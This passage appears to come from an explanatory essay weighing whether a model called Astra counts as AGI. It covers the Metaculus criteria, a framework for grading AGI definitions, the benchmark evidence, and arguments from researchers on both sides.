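A long-running question on the forecasting site Metaculus defines a general AI by four requirements, all of which one system must meet:

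1. It passes a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try to expose it and can send text, images and audio.
2. It assembles a detailed scale model of a Ferrari from the instructions, using suitable robotic equipment.
3. It answers at least 75% of questions correctly in every subject of a broad academic exam, and averages at least 90%.
4. It solves at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt.

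Astra probably meets the third and fourth requirements. OpenAI didn't publish Astra's scores on those two tests, but they are old and comparatively easy, and Astra got 96.0% on a much harder set of graduate-level science questions. Astra doesn't yet meet the Turing test requirement, because it would need a separate system to understand audio, and because imitating a person for two hours is a different skill from being useful. It also hasn't met the model car requirement, since nobody has publicly shown it building one. Astra therefore isn't a general AI by this definition.

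The four requirements are an odd mixture. The car-building requirement would exclude a brilliant lawyer who can't use their hands, and none of the four involves a long project or learning a new job. The best part of the definition is the rule that a single integrated system must meet all the requirements and be able, for example, to describe its progress while it builds the car. That rule excludes a set of specialist systems joined only by a program that assigns tasks to them, so OpenAI couldn't meet the definition by combining Astra with a speech system and a robot controller that had little to do with each other.

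An easier Metaculus question replaces the car with the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and the exam with a school mathematics test. It requires that the system's training data contain fewer than ten copies of that test. Outsiders can't verify this for a model trained on much of the internet, so they may be unable to confirm that a system meets every condition, even if it would easily reach the required score.

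### Judging the definitions

The checklists disagree partly because they measure different things. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, published in June 2026, proposes a way to judge definitions of AGI before applying them to a system. Aguilera Briones sorts the definitions by what they count as an achievement: performing tasks, replacing paid labor, reaching a level on a scale, matching a human profile of abilities, or learning new skills efficiently. A sixth position rejects yes-or-no verdicts.

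The framework grades each kind of definition on five criteria for how well it could settle a public dispute, rather than whether it is true. A definition does badly if its verdict depends on unstated choices, such as which humans it refers to. A separate audit covers who wrote the definition, who profits from a particular verdict, who certifies the result, whether outsiders can verify it, and who may change the rules.

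Definitions based on task performance are especially weak on breadth and autonomy. They are based on successes on a list that the person making the claim often chooses. A success also tends to count the same whether the system worked alone or a person set the goal, divided up the work and corrected it halfway through. "Better than humans at many tasks", for example, doesn't specify the range of tasks or how much help is allowed.

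Aguilera Briones applied the framework to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim succeeded only under a performance definition. It failed on the scale, the human profile and the learning tests, and it could not be judged under the labor definition without evidence that AI was replacing workers. Much of the claim's appeal came from combining an easy standard, "many tasks", with the phrase "well-educated adult" from a demanding one. *A Definition of AGI* requires a system to match such an adult in ten domains, including memory.

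The evidence on learning has changed the most since then. In 2025, the best competition entry solved 24% of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Astra scored 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2 and also mastered the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3. It would still score low on long-term memory in the human profile, and OpenAI published no direct evidence that companies could replace most of their workers with it. Applying the framework again, this time to Astra, might therefore show stronger support from the learning tests but still no agreement.

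The September claims would do badly in the audit. OpenAI wrote its own definitions and sells the model, Nvidia sells the chips, and neither Brockman nor Huang named anyone who could certify the claim. ARC Prize's evaluation is the main exception, but ARC Prize explicitly said it wasn't claiming that Astra was AGI. OpenAI's and Nvidia's financial interests don't make the claims false, but they are a reason to want a test that someone else designed and ran.

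One weakness of the framework, which Aguilera Briones acknowledges, is that the same person chose the definitions, scored them and ran the demonstration. Another scorer might give different grades. Aguilera Briones also argues that more evidence about capabilities may not settle the dispute, because "intelligence" is partly a term of praise and people disagree about what deserves it. This is true of disputes over definitions, but less true of verdicts on whether a particular system is AGI. If a future system passed all five kinds of test, people could agree that it was AGI while still disagreeing about which kind of test was best.

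### The best case for yes

The best case for calling Astra AGI starts with language. Agüera y Arcas of Google suggested to Musser that language is "AGI-complete", meaning that a machine that masters it gains a much broader capacity. To predict the next word of a physics textbook or a divorce petition, a model has to learn something about physics or divorce. People with brain damage can lose language and still do mathematics, but language models don't separate language from reasoning so cleanly. These models can also use other software for tasks they do poorly.

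On this view, models were already general in 2023 and have since become much more skilled. Astra adds expert-level performance in several fields and the ability to operate ordinary software. In mathematics, it helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, down from the previous record of 240. It also learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people needed. Few humans could match all of this, and humans are considered generally intelligent without having to be good at everything.

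This argument is convincing if AGI means a system with a wide range of abilities, some of them at expert level, but much less so if AGI requires a system to match experts reliably over long sequences of work. Astra completed only about 21% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, and Epoch AI would have rejected or revised everything Astra produced in Epoch's October test.

### The best case for no

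Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age he would "eat my hat" if people couldn't find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He also said that ARC-AGI-3 measures only fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency, and that because AGI is general, there will probably never be a single test for it. Walsh is almost certainly right that such trivial things exist, but one of them would disprove the claim that Astra is AGI only if the definition requires matching every human cognitive ability, rather than doing most tasks.

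Rebecca Johnson, an expert on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objects to the definitions. "Economically valuable work" depends on what a society chooses to pay for, so it favors productivity over care, ethical judgment and responsibility. "Generally smarter than humans" leaves unspecified which humans, at what, and with which tools. She doesn't believe that Astra has reached AGI, because there is no stable definition to judge it against. That reasoning shows only that the claim is unproven, since definitions this vague can't be used to refute it either.

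Two early AGI researchers gave Musser different reasons for doubt. Joscha Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a human mind and would learn better from far less reading. Ben Goertzel has used Astra and finds that it only does things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. Bach's standard would exclude people too, since he wants a system that learns better than we do. Goertzel's first point covers only the tasks he has tried with Astra. If it held for his whole job, it would support the claim that Astra is AGI, because a machine that did everything an expert can do, but faster, would easily qualify.

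Todd makes the most useful argument against the claim, although it predates Astra. Todd argues that if an AI met the charter's definition of AGI, employers should prefer to hire it over a human for almost any job, which was clearly not true in early 2026. A common reply is that models are already intelligent enough and only need better software around them. Todd answers that some of the gaps are in basic skills, and that AGI doesn't exist until someone has built the necessary software.

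Astra weakens parts of this case. It is much better at navigating a screen, one of the weaknesses Todd listed, and OpenAI has built some of the missing software, such as searchable notes for long jobs. But Astra's launch results don't directly test the other weaknesses on his list, such as organizing a contractor to decorate a bathroom. Doing well at a game that takes a few minutes to learn is weak evidence that Astra could manage such a project, where the contractor might stop answering the phone.

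Todd also worries that an early announcement makes AGI sound less important than it is. If people hear that AGI has arrived and their lives go on as before, they may conclude that there was never much to prepare for. Todd prefers more precise questions, such as whether AI can automate AI research. In early 2026, Todd estimated about a 25% chance that this would happen before 2029.
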